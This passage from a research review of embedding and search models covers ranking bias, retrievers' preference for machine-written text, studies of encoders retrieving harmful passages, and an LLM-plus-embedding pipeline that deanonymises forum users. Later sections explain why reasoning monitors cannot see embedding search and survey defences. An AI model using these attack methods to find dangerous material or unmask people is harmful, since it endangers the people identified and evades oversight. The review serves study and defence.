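An operator can select the same share of applicants from each group without changing the encoder. None of the hiring studies above measured this, but the example of groups A and B gives an idea of how much it lowers the average score of those selected. With a single cut-off for everyone, that average is 1.76 standard deviations above the overall average. Taking the top 10% of each group separately lowers it to 1.755, a loss of about 0.01.

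Balancing the list lowers the true average by that amount if the gap of 0.2 reflects a real difference in suitability. If the encoder's error causes the whole gap, balancing raises the true average by about the same amount, from 1.746 to 1.755. Either way, the quality of the shortlist barely changes, while the ratio between the groups goes from 0.70 to 1. These results are for a small gap and a large pool. With a bigger gap or only a few applicants, balancing could reduce quality much more.

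This is difficult because the operator has to know which group each applicant belongs to. Most of the CVs in Yu and colleagues' data didn't state a gender, and guessing it from a name would introduce errors. Using an applicant's group in a hiring decision also raises legal questions.

### Languages, dialects and writing styles

If an encoder was trained on little text in a language, people who search in that language may get worse results, and documents in it may rank too low for queries in other languages. Applicants who write in a dialect or a second language could also rank too low if their wording is rare in the training pairs.

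*Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) cites earlier studies in which dense retrievers favoured formal writing and their performance varied with the complexity of the query's language. Neither finding is about dialect, but a preference for formal writing would probably disadvantage some dialects.

The hiring studies don't show whether a CV's dialect or language affects its ranking. Wilson and Caliskan used only English CVs. Yu and colleagues' data included both English and Chinese, but their analysis of bias covered only gender. Yadav tested multilingual encoders on English text. Researchers could test this directly, following the design of the name experiments, by writing the same CV in two dialects or languages and ranking both versions against the same job. Speakers of each would have to check that the versions describe the same qualifications,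 since a bad translation could also affect the ranking.

### Do retrievers prefer machine-written text?

Several studies have found that retrievers rank machine-written passages above human-written ones with the same meaning, an effect called source bias. Xion and Nejdl confirmed this bias in three well-known retrievers, then tested whether it comes from the design of dense retrieval or from training. They used SciFact and a version of Natural Questions, mixing the original passages with Llama 2 rewrites of every passage.

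The table shows how often the right passage came first, in its human-written or its machine-written version, for the encoder Contriever.

| Contriever's training | SciFact, human | SciFact, machine | Natural Questions, human | Natural Questions, machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labelled pairs | 27.7% | 22.7% | 23.5% | 19.6% |
| Plus MS MARCO | 24.0% | 31.0% | 25.9% | 32.5% |
| Plus human text from the same collection | 26.0% | 30.7% | 41.7% | 14.6% |
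| Plus machine rewrites of that collection | 20.0% | 36.0% | 22.1% | 36.7% |

Contriever at first favoured human text, but training on MS MARCO, a dataset many developers use, reversed the preference. Training on human text from Natural Questions produced a strong preference for human text, while training on rewrites of the same passages produced the opposite preference. The preference therefore depends on the training data and isn't built into dense retrieval.

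Xion and Nejdl go further and report that MS MARCO consistently shifts rankings towards machine text, but their results are more mixed. They trained four encoders and tested each on both collections. After training, the encoder favoured machine text in first place in seven of the eight cases, but in three cases it had favoured machine text much more strongly before. Two of the encoders also became far worse at search, so their results are weak evidence about working encoders. One put the right human-written SciFact passage first for 3% of queries, down from 21.7%.

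The cause is still in dispute. One theory is that retrievers favour text with low perplexity, meaning text that is easy for a language model to predict, and machine-written text tends to have low perplexity. Xion and Nejdl checked whether the passage that an encoder scored higher also had lower perplexity under that encoder. It did about half the time or less, which is no more often than expected by chance. But they measured perplexity by attaching a word-predicting layer from an older model to an encoder that later training had changed, so the measurement may be unreliable.

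*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) proposes that this preference comes from the labels in training data. If the passages marked as relevant share surface features with machine-written text, the encoder learns to score text with those features higher, which would explain how training on human writing can produce a preference for machine writing. Length may also contribute, since the rewritten Natural Questions passages were about 13% shorter than the originals, and earlier work has found that retrievers are sensitive to length.

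Keyword search is less predictable. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) notes that keyword search sometimes favours human text and sometimes machine text. Hybrid search might therefore weaken the effect in one collection and strengthen it in another.

None of these experiments used CVs, but the same preference could reward applicants who have a chatbot rewrite theirs. Yu and colleagues' system might add to this advantage. It uses a language model to write an ideal CV for each job, attaches that text to the job description and finds the applicants whose CVs are most similar. An applicant whose CV came from a similar model could match the ideal CV's style as well as its content, though Yu and colleagues didn't test for this.

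Researchers have proposed offsetting the preference by changing the encoder or by adjusting the machine-written text. Xion and Nejdl's results suggest that changing the training data can have a large effect that is hard to control. After training on human text from Natural Questions, Contriever was almost three times as likely to rank the human version first as the machine version, although the two had the same meaning. It favoured the machine version when the human text came from SciFact instead.

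## Can search models be misused to find dangerous material or to identify people?

Experiments have shown that search models can be misused in both ways. Encoders match harmful requests to harmful passages much as they match harmless questions to answers, and safety training of the underlying language model did little to prevent this. Embeddings can also narrow tens of thousands of accounts to a shortlist that often includes a known person's account, though a text-generating model usually has to pick it out. It is much less clear how much either ability adds to what a determined person could do with older tools.

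### Harmful requests

In *Exploiting Instruction-Following Retrievers for Malicious Information Retrieval*, BehnamGhader, Meade and Reddy (2025) tested six retrievers, four of them built from text generators, on 520 harmful requests. The requests come from AdvBench, a list made for testing whether chatbots refuse, and cover cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, drugs, misinformation, harassment and other illegal activities. A small language model wrote an article answering each request. The researchers split the articles into 1,796 passages of up to 100 tokens and mixed them with passages from Wikipedia for the retrievers to search.

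| Retriever | Matching harmful passage first | Matching harmful passage in top five | Any harmful passage first | Answer to an ordinary question first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | 16.0% | 34.4% | 43.1% | 44.5% |
| Contriever | 50.2% | 71.9% | 90.8% | 40.6% |
| LLM2Vec | 61.4% | 81.9% | 99.0% | 50.9% |
| NV-Embed | 59.0% | 78.5% | 97.5% | 59.6% |
| Promptriever | 49.2% | 78.1% | 99.4% | 50.2% |
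| BGE-en-icl | 52.7% | 78.5% | 93.9% | 62.7% |

The last column uses Natural Questions. LLM2Vec ranked the matching harmful passage first for 61.35% of requests and NV-Embed for 59.04%. These figures probably understate how often a search returned something relevant. Twenty-four of the requests concern bombs, for example, so a retriever could return a passage written for a different bomb request and still fail the test.

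BehnamGhader and colleagues found that LLM2Vec ranked the right passage first for 71% of harassment requests, 65% of cybercrime requests and 50% of requests about chemical and biological weapons or drugs. Judging by their percentages, the last group had only 32 requests, so its margin of error is about 17 percentage points either way.

LLM2Vec and Promptriever were both built from language models with safety training, yet LLM2Vec scored highest of all the models tested at finding harmful material. Safety training mostly teaches a model to write refusals, but an encoder doesn't generate text. Contrastive training then rewards the encoder for giving a request and the text that answers it similar embeddings, whatever the subject.

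### Does better search mean more harmful search?

If that account is right, an encoder that improves at ordinary search should also improve at harmful search. BehnamGhader and colleagues report a strong correlation between the two, but six retrievers are too few to establish one. Correlations calculated from their results range from about 0.5 to 0.8, depending on the set of ordinary questions and on whether one counts only the first result or the top five. With six retrievers, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the usual level. The correlation for first results also depends heavily on DPR, which is the oldest model and the weakest at harmful search, and falls below 0.4 without it.

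A later experiment gives cleaner evidence because it varied model size but kept the training method the same. *LLM2Vec-Gen* (BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues, 2026), which mainly proposes a safer kind of encoder, also tested the harmful requests on ordinary encoders made from four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model. The right passage reached the top five results for 31.5% of requests with the smallest model, and for 46.7%, 50.8% and 54.2% with the successively larger ones. Scores on ordinary retrieval, reported for the three larger models, also rose with size.

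Those encoders were trained without labelled pairs of queries and documents, so their scores aren't comparable with the 2025 results. A newer retriever that scores below LLM2Vec's 81.9% isn't necessarily safer. Neither study tested the encoders that OpenAI and Google sell.

### Detailed instructions

Some retrievers accept instructions about what a good result should contain. To test whether such instructions help someone find a particular kind of harmful passage, BehnamGhader, Meade and Reddy took 50 requests and had a language model write ten passages for each. The passages on bombs, for instance, could differ in materials or tools. A language model then wrote a detailed query for each passage.

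Promptriever, which was trained to follow such instructions, ranked the intended passage 2.09 on average, where 0 is first place. The other nine passages on the same subject averaged between about 6 and 17. Someone can therefore ask for instructions that use only what they have at hand, not just for general instructions.

The test made this easier than it would be in practice, because the language model had read each passage before writing the query for it, while a real searcher wouldn't know what the archive contains. The main test also used only Promptriever, so it doesn't show how much the ability to follow instructions helped. An ordinary encoder might have done nearly as well with the extra detail.

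All the harmful passages in these experiments were machine-written, which may have raised the scores. Xion and Nejdl found that some retrievers rank machine-written text higher than human-written text, and an article written to answer a request probably matches that request better than an old forum post would. A guardrail model confirmed that the passages were harmful, but nobody checked whether the instructions would work.

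### What does search add?

A retriever can return only what is already in the collection, so one can argue that the danger comes from whoever published the material, and that restricting search does little good when anyone can read the text anyway. Public collections do contain dangerous material. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) has 987 harmful questions with answers drawn from Wikipedia, which served as the harmless part of the collection in the 2025 experiment.

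Search reduces the time and knowledge needed to find a passage, even when the material is public. At 20 seconds a passage, reading an archive of a million passages would take about 5,600 hours, or nearly three working years. Reading the top five results takes less than two minutes. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026) pairs harmful requests with real public web pages, but restricts the list to identified researchers who accept conditions on its use, out of concern that others could use it to collect the pages again. That precaution makes sense only if a good index of public pages is valuable to an attacker.

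Someone searching a million passages without dense retrieval would realistically use keyword search, which works well for an expert who knows the technical terms. Dense retrieval doesn't depend on shared words, so it should help most when the searcher doesn't know those terms. If so, it mainly increases the number of people who can find dangerous material. BehnamGhader, Meade and Reddy didn't include keyword search, so their results don't measure this effect. A direct test would give two groups of novices the same archive, one group with keyword search and the other with dense retrieval, and compare what they find and whether they can use it.

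The added risk is probably smallest on the public web, where people already have good search engines. It is probably larger for leaked files, internal archives and old message dumps that nobody could search well before. LLM2Vec ranked a harmful passage first for 99% of harmful requests, so the owner of such an archive could also search it with a list of such requests to help find documents to remove or restrict.

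### Recognising a writer by style

Encoders can also help identify people. An authorship embedding places texts by the same writer close together, whatever their subject. Training uses the contrastive loss described earlier. According to *Authorship identification under domain shift* (2023), texts by the same author form the matching pairs, and texts by other authors serve as the wrong answers. The trained encoder can compare texts by writers who weren't in its training data.

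An encoder can do well at authorship attribution by learning each writer's favourite subjects instead of their style. *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023) warns that it may be impossible to separate style from subject completely. In *Cross-Genre Authorship Attribution via LLM-Based Retrieve-and-Rerank* (2025), Agarwal, Barry and colleagues tried to discourage this shortcut by selecting the two documents by each author that differed most in content. They dropped authors whose two documents were still too similar, which left 197,559 authors.

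The researchers tested the encoder on texts from HIATUS, a programme of the US intelligence community's research agency, which also funded the work. HIATUS aims to identify authors and to protect their privacy. In one example, the query is a guide to making a curtain tie-back and the target is the same person's article about earthquakes in Turkey and Syria. The system had to find the target among tens of thousands of documents. The table shows how often a text by the query's author ranked in the top eight.

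| Method | Longer texts (median 581 words) | Medium texts (median 206 words) |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 (keywords) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SBERT (general-purpose encoder) | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| LUAR (earlier authorship encoder) | 7.2% | 18.2% |
| Agarwal and colleagues' encoder | 42.1% | 59.9% |
| The same encoder with a reranker | 48.3% | 68.4% |

A general-purpose encoder was useless here because the two texts had different subjects. The reranker helped only when it was trained on the right examples. When all the wrong answers in training resembled the query, it learned to reject any text on the query's subject, and its score on longer texts fell to 34.8%, below that of the encoder alone.

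These results can overstate the threat, because the right author always had a text in the collection and the system could offer eight guesses. Good scores on pairs of texts can be even more misleading. *PersonalBench* (2026) used LUAR to distinguish pairs of blog texts by the same author from pairs by different authors. Same-author pairs outscored different-author pairs 96% of the time (an AUC of 0.96) with five posts on each side, but only 76% of the time with one.

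If the scores for same-author and different-author pairs follow bell curves of the same width, an AUC of 0.96 means that about 0.7% of wrong authors score above a typical right one. That is usually nobody in a pool of 50 people, but about 660 in a pool of 100,000. Style alone may therefore be enough to identify a writer in a small office, but on a large website it produces only a long list of suspects.

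People have used authorship analysis for good purposes for centuries. Agarwal and colleagues trace it to about 1440, when Lorenzo Valla used textual evidence to show that the *Donation of Constantine* was a forgery. Later examples include the disputed authorship of *The Federalist Papers* and the investigation of the Unabomber, an American serial bomber. *Multi-author style detection with stylistic embeddings* (2026) applies style embeddings to documents that several people wrote. An online shop could use similar methods to look for fake reviews written by the same person. None of the studies here measured how well that would work, and a false match could get an honest customer banned.

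### Matching accounts by what people disclose

What people write about can also reveal who they are. Researchers were linking accounts across websites before current language models existed. *Trilateral Large-Scale OSN Account Linkability Study* (2015) used writing style to link accounts on Yelp, Twitter and Flickr, and *Digital Stylometry* (2016) combined language with posting times.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tried to find people's accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, from their LinkedIn profiles. They used 987 profiles whose owners had linked the two publicly, which supplied the right answers. They removed names, web addresses and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts and searched a pool of about 89,000 users. The attack works as follows:

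1. A language model summarises each forum user's posts, including details such as jobs, interests and places. It summarises the LinkedIn profiles too.
2. An encoder embeds the summaries, and similarity search returns the 100 forum users closest to each LinkedIn profile.
3. A language model picks the most likely candidate or none, and a stronger model checks the choice.
4. The attacker names the candidate only if the stronger model's confidence is above a chosen threshold.

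The table gives recall (here, the share of the 987 people correctly identified) at three levels of precision (the share of guesses that were right). The attacker can raise precision by guessing less often.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 98% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older matching method, without embeddings | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Embedding search alone | 26.3% | 16.1% | 4.4% |
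| Embedding search, then reasoning | 54.2% | 50.0% | 45.1% |

Lermen and colleagues emphasise the last column, where reasoning raised recall tenfold. That comparison is fragile because embedding search's 4.4% recall represents only 43 correct guesses, so a single wrong one would push precision below 99%. Its recall therefore depends on where its first few confident mistakes happened to fall. In a separate analysis in the same paper, the full attack's recall at 99% precision was also lower, at 33.0%. At 90% precision, where a few errors matter less, reasoning roughly doubled recall.

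The reasoning step also depends on the embedding search to make the attack practical. Without a shortlist, a language model would have to compare about 88 million pairs of profiles. With a shortlist of 100 candidates for each profile being matched, it compares fewer than 100,000. The language model then picks the right person from the shortlist, or rejects all the candidates if none fits.

In a test on Reddit, embedding search was again better at narrowing down candidates than at confirming a match. Lermen and colleagues split users' comment histories into two parts at least a year apart and tried to match 5,000 earlier parts to a pool of 10,000 later ones. For about 80% of users, the right match was among the 15 closest embeddings, but similarity was a poor guide to which match to trust. The full attack identified a third of the users at 99% precision, about twice as many as embedding search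 alone.

People who disclosed more were much easier to identify. In another test, the attack used only opinions about films that users had posted in different Reddit communities. At 90% precision, it identified 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned at least ten.

### How far do these results carry over?

People who link their forum account to LinkedIn probably take less care to hide than those who want to stay anonymous. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that this may inflate recall. They expect the rate of false accusations to carry over better, but precision also depends on how many of the people searched for have an account in the pool at all. In the main tests, everyone did. In general,

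precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

where π is the share of people who have a matching account, T is the share of those whom the attack matches correctly, and M is the share whom it matches to the wrong account. F is the share of people without an account whom the attack still matches to somebody.

In the test on split Reddit histories, Lermen and colleagues report that the attack keeps about 9% recall at 90% precision even if only one person in 10,000 has a match. Their data can't establish this, because they estimated the false-match rate from only about 5,000 people without a match. Even one false match among them would make that rate 0.02%, twice the share of people who have a match, and hold precision to at most 33%. The reported result therefore requires a threshold at which none of the 5,000 had a false match. But finding none in 5,000 is consistent with a true rate of up to about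 0.06%, and at that rate precision would be about 1.5%. An attacker who searches a huge population for a few people could wrongly accuse far more people than they correctly identify.

Larger pools also make matching harder. As the pool grew from 1,000 to 89,000 forum users, recall at 90% precision fell from 68% to 55% for the full attack and from 48% to 27% for embedding search. Extending these trends to a million users gives about 45% and 12%, but nobody has tested a pool of that size.

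AI agents that search the open web can identify people without first building their own pool of candidates. Lermen and colleagues' agent identified 226 of 338 Hacker News users at 90% precision, for $1 to $4 per profile. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found that agents scored 79.2% at matching sparse film ratings to people, compared with 56.0% for an older method. These results provide little evidence about embeddings. Lermen and colleagues note that they can't separate the agent's contribution from the search engine's, and *AgentDoxx* (2026) notes that earlier work hadn't systematically measured what web search adds.

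### Anonymous conversations with chatbots

Embeddings can also identify some people without a reasoning step. Some services remove users' names and network addresses before forwarding their messages to a chatbot company. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the company could still recognise its existing customers. In the attack, the company embeds each anonymous conversation and compares it with past conversations from known users.

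The researchers tested the attack on two public collections. WildChat has general conversations from about 25,000 users, and SWE-Chat has conversations between 146 programmers and their coding tools. They set the attack to mistake no more than 10% of unknown users for known ones. At that setting, it linked at least one conversation to the right person for 50 to 75% of known users in SWE-Chat and up to about 10% in WildChat, compared with at most 5% and 1% for random guessing.

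The SWE-Chat figure comes from only about 30 people. Programmers also tend to return to the same project, so the embeddings may have reflected the project more than the person, even though the researchers had removed file paths and project names. On WildChat, counting short strings of characters sometimes worked as well as embeddings.

A false-recognition rate of 10% is also high. Suppose 1,000 people use the anonymous service and the company already knows 100 of them. At the WildChat rates, it would correctly recognise about 10 of the 100 and wrongly recognise up to 90 of the other 900. That is too unreliable to name an individual, but it might be good enough for an advertiser.

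Rewriting messages to hide personal details and style barely protected users. A user counts as identified if the attack links any one of their conversations, so a defence has to work on all of them. In preliminary tests, using a language model to rerank the matches didn't improve the attack, although it did in Lermen and colleagues' experiments. Chatbot messages are short (a median of 45 to 58 words per conversation), so they may give a model less to reason about.

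### Profiles and message archives

Anyone who holds many messages from each person can also build profiles without trying to identify anybody. Unlike the attribute-inference attacks described earlier, this doesn't require leaked vectors, because the attacker can embed the messages directly. OpenAI's method of averaging a customer's reviews into one vector would work equally well on an employee's messages. Comparing each employee's vector with descriptions of traits would then rank staff by apparent political views, health or intention to resign.

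Before summarising the Reddit histories, Lermen and colleagues used a separate language model to filter out uninformative comments. They told it to keep a user's first comment in a community about diabetes or Portland, whatever it said, because taking part may reveal an illness or a home city. They also cite AutoProfiler, a system of language-model agents whose developers report extracting personal attributes with 85 to 92% accuracy.

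An employer or a government could search a whole archive in the same way. Staff would embed every message once, then type a description such as "unhappy about safety and thinking of telling a journalist". The search might find even people who avoided obvious words. BehnamGhader, Meade and Reddy warn that retrievers will help people search leaked messages for home addresses and other personal information, though they didn't test this. Lermen and colleagues warn that governments could unmask dissidents and journalists, and that companies could link forum posts to customer records. Neither paper documents an employer or government doing this, and such searches would be hard to detect from outside.

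Ranking can also endanger innocent people, because a top-k search returns k results even if no message in the archive fits the description. If an investigator at a company with no leakers asks for the 20 employees most likely to leak documents, the system will still return 20 names. Lermen and colleagues' attack can finish without naming anyone, but a plain similarity search can do so only if the operator sets a minimum score. Choosing that score requires known examples of leakers and of innocent staff, which few employers have.

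## Which safety tools built for text generation carry over?

Red-teaming, benchmarks, logs and documentation carry over to embeddings and search, but they need different measurements. Tools that check generated text mostly don't carry over. Developers can partly replace refusal training by retraining an encoder so that harmful queries return harmless results. This worked well in one study of image search, but in text search it cut harmful results by only about a fifth.

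The table first lists tools that act on the model, then those that act on text, and finally those that act on tests and records.

| Tool | What it needs | Counterpart in embedding or search | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | A model that can write a refusal | Retraining the encoder to move harmful queries away from harmful items | Large effect in image search, modest effect in text search |
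| Interpretability | Access to the model's internal values | Splitting an embedding into labelled features | Labels help people predict rankings but miss part of what the vector holds |
| Input guardrails | A request whose wording shows the harm | Filters on queries | Little use when the query is innocent |
| Output guardrails | A written answer | Filters on stored or returned documents | One widely used filter is less accurate on documents |
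| Monitoring of written reasoning | Reasoning in words | None for an encoder | Not applicable |
| Watermarking | Generated text | A hidden shift in vectors that passes into copied encoders | Reveals copying in tests, but doesn't reduce the harms covered here |
| Red-teaming | A way to recognise failure | Attempts at inversion, poisoning and harmful search | Strong, with many published attacks |
| Benchmarks | Answers to score | Counts of harmful results, or of people selected from each group | Available, but separate from the usual quality tests |
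| Usage monitoring | Records of requests and answers | Logs of queries and results, studied in bulk | Little direct evidence |
| Documentation | Test results to report | Model cards for encoders | Warnings but no safety figures in the example below |

### Why some tools fail as they stand

An encoder can't decline a harmful request the way a chatbot can, so the search returns something for every query unless the operator sets a minimum score. That minimum only rejects poor matches, and a harmful request may have an excellent match in the archive.

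Some developers monitor a chatbot by reading the reasoning it writes before answering. This method doesn't work for an encoder, which writes nothing, or for the reranker described earlier, which produces only the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The attack that Lermen and colleagues used to identify forum users includes steps in which a language model writes, so that model's provider might notice the misuse. But the embedding search that narrows 89,000 accounts to 100 produces no reasoning to read, and it can run on the attacker's own computer, where no provider would see it.

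Unfair ranking is also hard to catch, but because each result can look fine on its own. In the earlier example of two groups of applicants, the top 10% included 11.7% of group A and 8.3% of group B. If 50 people from each group apply for a job, a shortlist of ten would have about six from A and four from B. That split could easily happen by chance, so a guardrail that checked one shortlist at a time would miss the gap. An auditor would need records of about 2,400 applicants to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual level of significance.

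### Filters on queries and documents

A guardrail in front of a search system can stop a plainly worded harmful request. But in most of the harms described so far, the query is innocent. The victim of a poisoned search types an ordinary question, a recruiter searches for a nurse, and someone trying to unmask an anonymous author may submit only a sample of that person's writing. Even when the request is harmful, a filter checks the words while the retriever uses the vector, and Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2026) found in *Query Obfuscation with Embedding-Optimized Noise (EON)* that the two can conflict.

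Operators can instead filter documents, either when they enter the collection or when a search returns them. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) filtered the Wikipedia paragraphs that a keyword search returned for 5,592 harmful questions. They used Llama Guard 2, a guardrail model from Meta, but it had limited accuracy on documents because it was trained mainly on chatbot responses. So they added a general language model as a second judge and counted a paragraph as harmful only if both agreed. By that standard, 5.3% of searches returned a harmful answer among the top five paragraphs, most often about malware. Requiring agreement reduces false alarms but misses more harmful text, so the true share may be higher.

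False alarms matter when an operator scans a whole archive. Suppose 1,000 of a million documents are harmful, and a filter catches 90% of those but also flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 900 harmful documents and 9,990 harmless ones. Staff would have to review nearly 11,000 documents, or the archive would lose thousands of harmless ones.

### Retraining the encoder for image search

CLIP, an OpenAI model, embeds images and captions in the same space, so a caption can be used to find a matching picture. *ShieldCLIP* (Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues, 2026) retrains CLIP so that unsafe queries return benign items. It improves on Safe-CLIP, a version the same group published in 2024.

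The training data consists of 195,000 sets of four items: a real photograph, its caption, a version of the caption that a language model rewrote around a harmful concept, and an image generated from the rewrite. The generated items aren't always harmful. A caption about fraud, for instance, may lead to a picture of an ordinary office. Safe-CLIP's training treated every generated item as unsafe, but both the text and the image were unsafe in only 52.3% of the generated pairs. For ShieldCLIP, Poppi and colleagues used automatic classifiers to label the text and the image separately.

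Let E be the encoder in training and E₀ a frozen copy of the original. For a safe item x, training minimises

−cos(E(x), E₀(x))

which keeps its vector where it was. For an unsafe item u whose safe counterpart is x, it minimises

−cos(E(u), E₀(x))

which pulls the unsafe item's vector towards the safe one. Contrastive terms keep captions matched to their images. These turned out to be essential. Without them, captions never retrieved a harmful image first, but unsafe images retrieved harmful text first every time.

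The table shows the percentage of unsafe queries whose first result was harmful. ViSUv2 is the new dataset, and ViSU is the older one that the group used to train Safe-CLIP. The real unsafe images come from three other collections.

| Search | CLIP | Safe-CLIP | ShieldCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text to image, ViSUv2 | 95.2 | 62.9 | 3.5 |
| Text to image, ViSU | 90.9 | 51.4 | 14.4 |
| Text to image, real unsafe images | 48–57 | 8–16 | 0.0–0.3 |
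| Image to text, ViSUv2 | 95.4 | 71.2 | 20.8 |
| Image to text, ViSU | 90.5 | 57.7 | 22.6 |

The new data and the new training method both contributed. Training with Safe-CLIP's method on the new data reduced the first figure from 62.9% to 34.9%, training with ShieldCLIP's method on the old data reduced it to 34.5%, and training with ShieldCLIP's method on the new data reduced it to 3.5%.

That figure may overstate how well the method works, because the test items came from the same process as the training items. The 14.4% on ViSU is a better guide to how it handles unfamiliar material. The labels are also imperfect. In a check of 1,000 generated pairs, people agreed with 86% of the text labels and 81% of the image labels. Errors on that scale make the exact rates uncertain, but they can't explain a fall from 95.2% to 3.5%.

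Retraining lowered accuracy on some ordinary tasks. The encoder's accuracy at recognising types of food fell from 88.1% to 79.5%. On five other image classification tests, the change ranged from −2.6 to +3.3 percentage points.

Unlike a refusal, redirection may also go unnoticed by the user. Someone who searches an archive for evidence of violence and gets peaceful scenes could conclude that the archive contains none. The 28 categories in the dataset include suicide, discrimination and mental health issues, which people often have good reasons to search for. Moderators would need the original encoder to find and remove harmful images. People with bad intentions can also download that encoder, so ShieldCLIP mainly protects search services whose operators choose to use it.

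### Encoding the answer instead of the question

A model with safety training would refuse many harmful requests if someone asked it to write an answer. LLM2Vec-Gen, the safer kind of encoder that BehnamGhader and colleagues proposed in 2026, makes use of this by embedding the answer that the model would probably give. For a harmful request, that answer is often a refusal, which should lie further from the instructions the user wants. Training works as follows:

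1. A language model answers 160,000 ordinary questions and instructions.
2. An existing encoder turns each answer r into a vector e.
3. The researchers add ten special tokens to the end of each question. The language model processes them, and small added layers turn the results into ten vectors and then into a single embedding ê.
4. Training adjusts only the special tokens and the added layers, so that ê moves close to e and the language model can reconstruct the answer from the ten vectors.

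The loss adds the two goals together:

loss = ‖e − ê‖² − log P(r | the ten vectors)

After training, the model can embed a query in one pass without writing the answer. The table shows how often the matching harmful passage appeared in the top five results for the 520 harmful requests described earlier.

| Size of Qwen3 model (parameters) | Ordinary encoder | LLM2Vec-Gen |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 31.5% | 25.2% |
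| 1.7 billion | 46.7% | 36.2% |
| 4 billion | 50.8% | 42.5% |
| 8 billion | 54.2% | 45.0% |

LLM2Vec-Gen reduced harmful retrieval by 16 to 23% at every model size, but most of it remained. Moving to a larger model can cancel this reduction, since the largest LLM2Vec-Gen model found harmful passages almost as often as the ordinary 1.7-billion-parameter encoder. Better search usually comes with more harmful retrieval, but LLM2Vec-Gen reduced harmful retrieval while beating the ordinary encoder on ordinary retrieval tests at two of the three sizes reported. It was slightly worse on those tests at the third size.

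The wording of refusals may explain why the effect is modest. When BehnamGhader and colleagues decoded the embeddings of harmful requests, they got refusals that named the forbidden topic, such as fraud or malware. They present this as an advantage because it lets later software distinguish between kinds of harmful requests. But a refusal to explain fraud is still about fraud, so its embedding may stay fairly close to that of instructions for committing it.

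The encoder's safety also depends on which model writes the training answers. An encoder trained on answers from the smallest Qwen3 model retrieved more harmful passages than an ordinary encoder did. A developer who reuses this method therefore has to check the answers as well as the finished encoder.

### Reading what an embedding contains

Interpretability is the closest substitute for reading a model's reasoning. One of its main tools is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a vector as a combination of a few features from a long list. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, were among the first to apply it to text embeddings, using more than 420,000 abstracts of scientific papers. Leaving out a constant term, the approximation d̂ of an embedding d is

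d̂ = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + zₘwₘ

where each w is the fixed direction of one feature and each z is that feature's strength in the text. Training makes d̂ as close to d as possible while keeping nearly all the z's at zero. The product with a query then splits into one part per feature:

q · d̂ = z₁(q · w₁) + z₂(q · w₂) + … + zₘ(q · wₘ)

Suppose a CV is at (0.8, 0.6), where the first direction stands for nursing and the second for formal English. A query at (0.96, 0.28) gives it a score of 0.77 + 0.17 = 0.94. An auditor could see that 0.17 of the score came from formal English and ask whether the job requires it.

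Park, Kim and Ko (2025), in *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, tested whether people can use the features that sparse autoencoders extract from embeddings. They trained the autoencoders on the vectors of 8.8 million web passages and had a language model describe each feature in a few words. Given only the descriptions and strengths of one passage's features, people picked that passage out of ten 94.3% of the time. In another test, people saw a query, two passages and the features of each. They correctly predicted which passage the encoder would rank higher 90 to 94% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Some of that accuracy may have come from reading the passages.

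The version that people judged used about 32 features per text and missed 19% of the variation among the vectors. When Park and colleagues searched with the approximate vectors, one standard measure of search quality fell from 0.411 to 0.328. Using 128 features raised it to 0.371 but made the features less distinct. A language model could pick out an unrelated passage mixed in with a feature's top examples 86% of the time with 32 features and 76% with 128. The small shift in score that a name causes could be in the part that the features miss, so an explanation that doesn't mention gender doesn't prove that the ranking is fair.

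An operator can avoid this gap by ranking with the features directly. *Latent Terms* (Clavié, Lee and colleagues, 2026) extracted 32,768 features from each of several encoders and indexed them as if they were words, using the keyword method BM25. Across 15 collections, average search quality rose from 0.415 to 0.474 for Contriever and from 0.521 to 0.526 for a stronger encoder, Nomic. It fell from 0.547 to 0.500 for a model that stores many vectors per document. With this method, every point of a document's score comes from a feature that an auditor can look up. But most features stand for broad topics, such as archaeology, so they may not explain why one nurse ranks above another.

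People can also change a system by adjusting its features. Kang, Wang and Xiong (2024), in *Interpret and Control Dense Retrieval with Sparse Latent Features*, did this to rank documents with a particular perspective higher. An operator might use the same method to reduce the effect of an irrelevant feature, or to favour a political viewpoint without telling anyone. For text classifiers, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, built a tool that shows how each feature relates to the model's predictions and errors. An auditor could use it to look for a feature, such as one for a dialect, that often accompanies wrong decisions.

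The language model in LLM2Vec-Gen can also turn the embedding's ten vectors back into readable text. In a test on 100 queries from three datasets, more than 81% of the decoded texts were valid responses to the query. Without the reconstruction goal in training, almost none were. Decoding helps an auditor, but if a system stored the ten vectors, anyone who copied them and had the trained model could also read roughly what each user had asked about.

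### Watermarks that reveal a copied encoder

Text watermarks hide a pattern in generated words so that software can recognise them as machine-written. Embedding watermarks instead help a company prove that someone copied its encoder. *Rotation, Scale, and Translation Resilient Black-box Fingerprinting for Intellectual Property Protection* (2025) describes how a thief can send many texts to a paid encoder, collect the vectors and train a new model to reproduce them. *Watermarks for Embeddings-as-a-Service Large Language Models* (2025) lists five requirements for a good watermark: it must be hard to notice, leave the vectors useful, survive attempts to remove it, carry over into the copied model, and not flag models that weren't copied.

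Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Localized Watermarking for Copyright Protection in Embedding-as-a-Service*, designed a watermark called GeoMark, which works as follows:

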